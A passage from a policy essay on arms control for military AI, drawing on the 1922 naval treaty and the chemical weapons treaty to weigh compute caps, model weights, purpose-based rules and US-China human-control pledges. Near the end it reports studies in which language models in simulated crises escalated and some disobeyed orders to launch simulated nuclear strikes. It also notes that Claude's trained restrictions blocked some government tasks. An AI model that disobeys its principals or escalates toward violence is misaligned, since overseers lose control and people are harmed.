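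A cap on size suits this remedy because an inspector needs only the total number of operations, not the purpose, the data or the results. Vaynman and Volpe's expectation that AI inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings applies to a rule about military use, but much less to a rule about scale. MIRI's draft gives up part of this advantage because it requires the code and access to the data for every medium-sized run, mainly so that inspectors can check for forbidden methods. It does allow more automated checks and less foreign access at sensitive sites, such as military data centres.

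A freeze might also make some secrets less valuable. A laboratory's training methods are worth stealing if a rival can use them in its next model, and under MIRI's draft neither country could build a large one. Under Daley's milder agreement the race would continue, so the secrets would keep their value. Information about how fast a country could mobilise its chips would stay sensitive under both agreements, since it would matter most if the treaty collapsed.

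Monitors also have to work quickly. Daley points out that if they discover a forbidden run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, they learn of it too late to prevent it. Daley therefore wants checks during training, with penalties agreed in advance. The naval powers could have scrapped an illegal battleship even after its launch, but a copied model may be in too many places to destroy.

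## Model weights, algorithms and rules based on purpose

Governments could at least try to limit the number of chips and training runs. Weights and algorithms do much worse on the five tests drawn from the 1922 treaty because they are information. A copied model is hard to destroy because its weights are a file. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a stick of gum.

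### Weights

A treaty could count either copies or distinct models. Counting copies is pointless, because an owner can make another in minutes and delete it before an inspector arrives. Counting distinct models is more promising, since each large one needs thousands of chips to train. An inspector could identify a declared model by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file. But the hash changes if the owner alters a single parameter, so a lightly retrained copy would look like a new model unless the inspector could compare the two files.

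Satellites cannot detect model weights, and Hickey notes that such small files are easy to move unnoticed. Few companies can train a leading model, and training is slow, but anyone who has the weights can copy them quickly. Whether models meet the tests for slow building and few producers therefore depends on whether the developer keeps the weights secret.

Many developers publish their models' weights. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the score of each major open-weight model and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates a lag of 4.4 months based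 on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

Open-weight models are further behind at breaking into computers. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

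Under the 1922 treaty a battleship had to last 20 years, while a closed model leads the best models the public can download by three to seven months. The true lead is somewhat longer because, as Raschka points out, companies may reach a given score before they release a model. Even so, a government that kept one model's weights out of foreign hands would gain only months unless it also stopped others from training and publishing their own models.

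Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, and users can remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model. Governments have mostly allowed developers to publish weights. According to Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Model weights also fail the test of differing from civilian goods. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari et al., 2026) describes armed forces in several countries that use commercial developers' models. The French company Mistral supplies models to its country's armed forces, starting with tasks such as maritime surveillance. Norinco, a Chinese state arms maker, has shown a combat vehicle that runs on DeepSeek. The American military used Anthropic's Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's leader, though nobody has confirmed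 what Claude was used for.

### Algorithms

Hickey rates each part of AI by how easily an outsider could tell military from civilian use. Algorithms get the lowest rating, "very low". Data gets "low", computing power "low/medium" and military hardware "high".

Algorithms spread through published papers and through the people who know them. Any laboratory that reads DeepSeek's report on V4.1-Flash can try its new training method. The leading American companies publish less, but their engineers change jobs and take what they know with them. A government can't erase this knowledge the way it can scrap a ship, so the remaining option is to control the research itself, as the draft treaty on superintelligence proposes.

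Data is slightly more revealing. An inspector could learn little about a developer's plans from the general text and images used early in training, but might learn a lot from the smaller set used later to specialise the model. Hickey gives the example of satellite images chosen to teach a model to spot an enemy's missiles. They would be good evidence of a military purpose, provided the owner had kept them and handed them over.

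### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

If governments cannot ration weights, they could restrict how people use them. Anthropic tried this by contract with the American military, which led to a public quarrel and two lawsuits.

The facts come mainly from *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had versions made for national security work. The Pentagon's terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

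In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and Anthropic believed existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, replied that other suppliers had raised no such concerns and would never hold a veto. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk.

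The courts have disagreed about this. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold a parallel exclusion under a different law. The majority held that Anthropic's restrictions had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the court probably will.

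The California court found that the limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. The military version gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores. To verify compliance with a treaty, a foreign inspector would need far more access than Anthropic had.

Restrictions trained into the model have more effect. The D.C. Circuit noted that they had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. In one case, the ordinary commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But an army that dislikes one model's refusals can choose another model, or retrain an open-weight one until it stops refusing.

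The dispute is weaker evidence on whether the United States would accept a treaty. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The Pentagon seems to have objected less to the limit than to a supplier's power to set it. Anthropic's terms also restrained only the American side, whereas a treaty would restrain China too.

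### A purpose rule for AI

Under the chemical treaty, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit. A similar rule for AI would need an equivalent of poisoning, meaning a method of warfare that states agree to give up. They have not agreed on one. Two plausible candidates are killing people without a human decision and using computer attacks to shut down civilian services such as hospitals and waterworks. A rule that covered both might read:

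1. An AI system is a prohibited weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its abilities, connections and permissions fit that purpose.
2. Permitted purposes are civilian work, defence against attack, and any other military purpose. None of them may involve attacking people without a human decision to do so, or disabling civilian services through their computers.
3. An AI system is a model together with the software, data and equipment through which it acts.
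4. Each government must ensure that everyone on its territory keeps to the permitted purposes.

The third clause is necessary because weights have no purpose by themselves. Hickey writes that whether a system is civilian or military depends on who uses it. The first clause replaces the chemical treaty's quantities with connections and permissions, which are easier to relate to a system's purpose.

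The draft rule allows an army to take a commercial model that describes photographs, retrain it on drone footage and use it to propose targets to an officer, who examines each one and decides whether to attack.

The army then changes one setting so that the system fires whenever it is at least 95 per cent confident. The system is now a prohibited weapon, although its weights are the same as before. The company that trained the original model has done nothing wrong, just as a firm does nothing wrong by selling chlorine to a waterworks. The D.C. Circuit's opinion describes a similar use of Claude as a possibility, in which the model identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike.

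Many real systems would fall between these two. If the system proposes 600 targets in a ten-hour shift and one officer has to approve them all, the time for each is:

10 × 3,600 ÷ 600 = 60 seconds

A minute may be enough to confirm that a vehicle is a tank. With 6,000 targets, the officer would have six seconds for each and would probably approve whatever the system proposed. A treaty could cap the number of approvals per officer per hour, so that a rule about purpose would again depend partly on a count. But the army would keep the records and could enter false times.

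The drone footage would show an inspector that the system was military, but not whether an officer had to approve each attack. Finding a connection between the model and the weapon would be little help either, because a drone that waits for an officer's approval also needs that connection. In a war, the enemy could jam the radio link and watch whether the drones kept choosing new targets. If they did, no distant operator could be approving the attacks, but by then the prohibited weapon would already be in use.

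A government might train a model to protect its power stations by searching their software for flaws. To confirm that a flaw is real, the model often has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. An attacker needs the same ability, so an inspector who tested what the model can do could not rule out either purpose. The networks it connects to are a better clue, because a defender needs access to its own networks but would find it hard to explain a standing connection to a foreign waterworks.

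What the government does with the flaws is also revealing. A defender normally reports them to the software's maker, whereas an attacker keeps quiet. If the model found 1,000 flaws in widely used programs and the government reported 940 of them:

1,000 − 940 = 60 flaws unexplained

This is the same check that inspectors make on an ink maker's thiodiglycol. Software has an advantage here, because an inspector could rerun the model on the same programs to see roughly how many flaws it finds. But the inspector would then have a list of unrepaired flaws in the host's systems, and few governments would agree to that.

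The draft rule also lets armies attack military computers, as the Pentagon's terms with Anthropic did. The government could say it was keeping the 60 flaws to use against enemy radar. The inspector could not disprove this claim, because hospitals and radar stations may run some of the same software.

Delay might protect hospitals better than the rule would. If the strongest model for finding flaws is closed, and open-weight models take six or seven months to match it, defenders with early access have about half a year to fix the flaws. Hickey similarly suggests that companies give vetted researchers access to model versions with more dangerous abilities.

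### Where the chemical precedent stops

The chemical treaty bans one narrow class of weapon, but armies want AI for intelligence, planning, supply, targeting and cyber operations. France alone plans to invest €2 billion in military AI by 2030, according to Grantland and colleagues. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military law at the University of Copenhagen, warns in an essay for the Hoover Institution that attempts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power.

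A government worried about a rival's military AI might therefore settle for the rival having less of it, as the naval powers settled for fewer battleships. A rule based on purpose cannot achieve that, because it does not limit the amount of a permitted use. Under the draft rule, an army could connect a million drones to AI as long as people made the decisions to attack. Negotiators working on such a rule could not bargain over each country's share, as they did in 1922, because the rule sets no quantities.

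The chemical treaty also uses quantity as evidence of purpose. With software, one copy of a model is enough for either a bank or an army, so the only useful quantity is the computing power that runs it. Suppose an army analyses video from 1,000 drones, with one image a second from each and 1,000 tokens per image, using a model with 13 billion active parameters:

1,000 × 1,000 × 2 × 13 billion = 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

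2.6 × 10¹⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 65 H100s

Even if the army needed ten times as many chips as this estimate, they would fit in a small part of one data centre. In this respect AI is more like chlorine than thiodiglycol, because the amount needed for an attack is too small to notice among its ordinary uses.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent measurement, because research into how models work internally has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. At a hearing in the Anthropic case in May 2026, Judge Neomi Rao spoke of "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg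 Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Li, Zhu and Lyu, in *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, are more hopeful. They propose to regulate model weights directly and to sort models into legal tiers by a risk score:

R = α × log₁₀(C) + β × D + γ × A

Here C is the scale of computation, D the sensitivity of the data and A the degree of autonomy, while α, β and γ set how much each counts. Because of the logarithm, a tenfold increase in computation adds only α to the score. An inspector could estimate C from the chips. Autonomy is harder to estimate because it is not a property of the weights; the army in the targeting example raised it by changing a setting.

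Li and colleagues suggest checking models with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A government might prove that a particular model file had passed an agreed test, but it could not prove that it had no other model files or that it would keep using the model as it had during the test.

The legal side of the chemical precedent applies better to AI. A purpose rule would cover models not yet invented, much as Article II covered Novichok agents before they were on any list. It would also make governments answerable for their companies and give other states a standard for judging an attack afterwards. Trabucco attributes much of the chemical treaty's strength to the taboo against gas, which inspections and near-universal condemnation reinforced, but most military uses of AI carry no such taboo.

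Physical equipment is still the easiest part of a military AI system to judge. Hickey recalls that in 2009 Vladimir Putin supported American plans to put the Aegis missile defence system in the Black Sea, because it would have done little against Russian missiles. A more general model might learn to track other missiles, but the interceptors would still have a limited range. This favours rules about the weapons AI controls over rules about the model itself.

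### Promises of human control

The United States and China have so far made only promises. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Grantland and colleagues describe this as an agreement on autonomous weapons, but the White House account mentioned human control only for nuclear weapons.

Broader declarations have attracted more support from other countries than from the United States and China. In 2023 the United States issued one that asked armed forces to use AI lawfully and to let their own staff audit it. Britain, Japan and every European Union member signed it, but China did not. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI signed another declaration, which the United States and China both declined to sign.

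*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

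The scope of this promise is unclear. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as covering major strikes and notes that neither government has explained how it will work. Bessent's version could apply to anything from launching a missile to deciding which lorry to repair first. "Involved" is also weak, since it could describe an officer who approves every shot or one who only switches the system on.

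Outsiders cannot check the nuclear promise, because launch procedures are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. But each government has its own reasons to keep it, since neither wants software to start a nuclear war. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. These models are now out of date, but the results give generals a reason to keep launch decisions for themselves.

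The incentives are different for drones and missile defence, because waiting for a human decision may mean losing. The American military has said that it used advanced AI tools in the conflict with Iran. It also said that humans made the final decisions, but outsiders have no independent evidence of this.

Governments could make such statements more credible by publishing their rules for approving attacks or inviting observers to exercises. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that such confidence-building measures may be more realistic for now than formal limits. The new incident channel could also help. If an American drone fired on a Chinese ship, Beijing could ask within hours who had approved the attack and demand the record. But the record would come from the American military, which would have a strong incentive to show that a person had made the decision.
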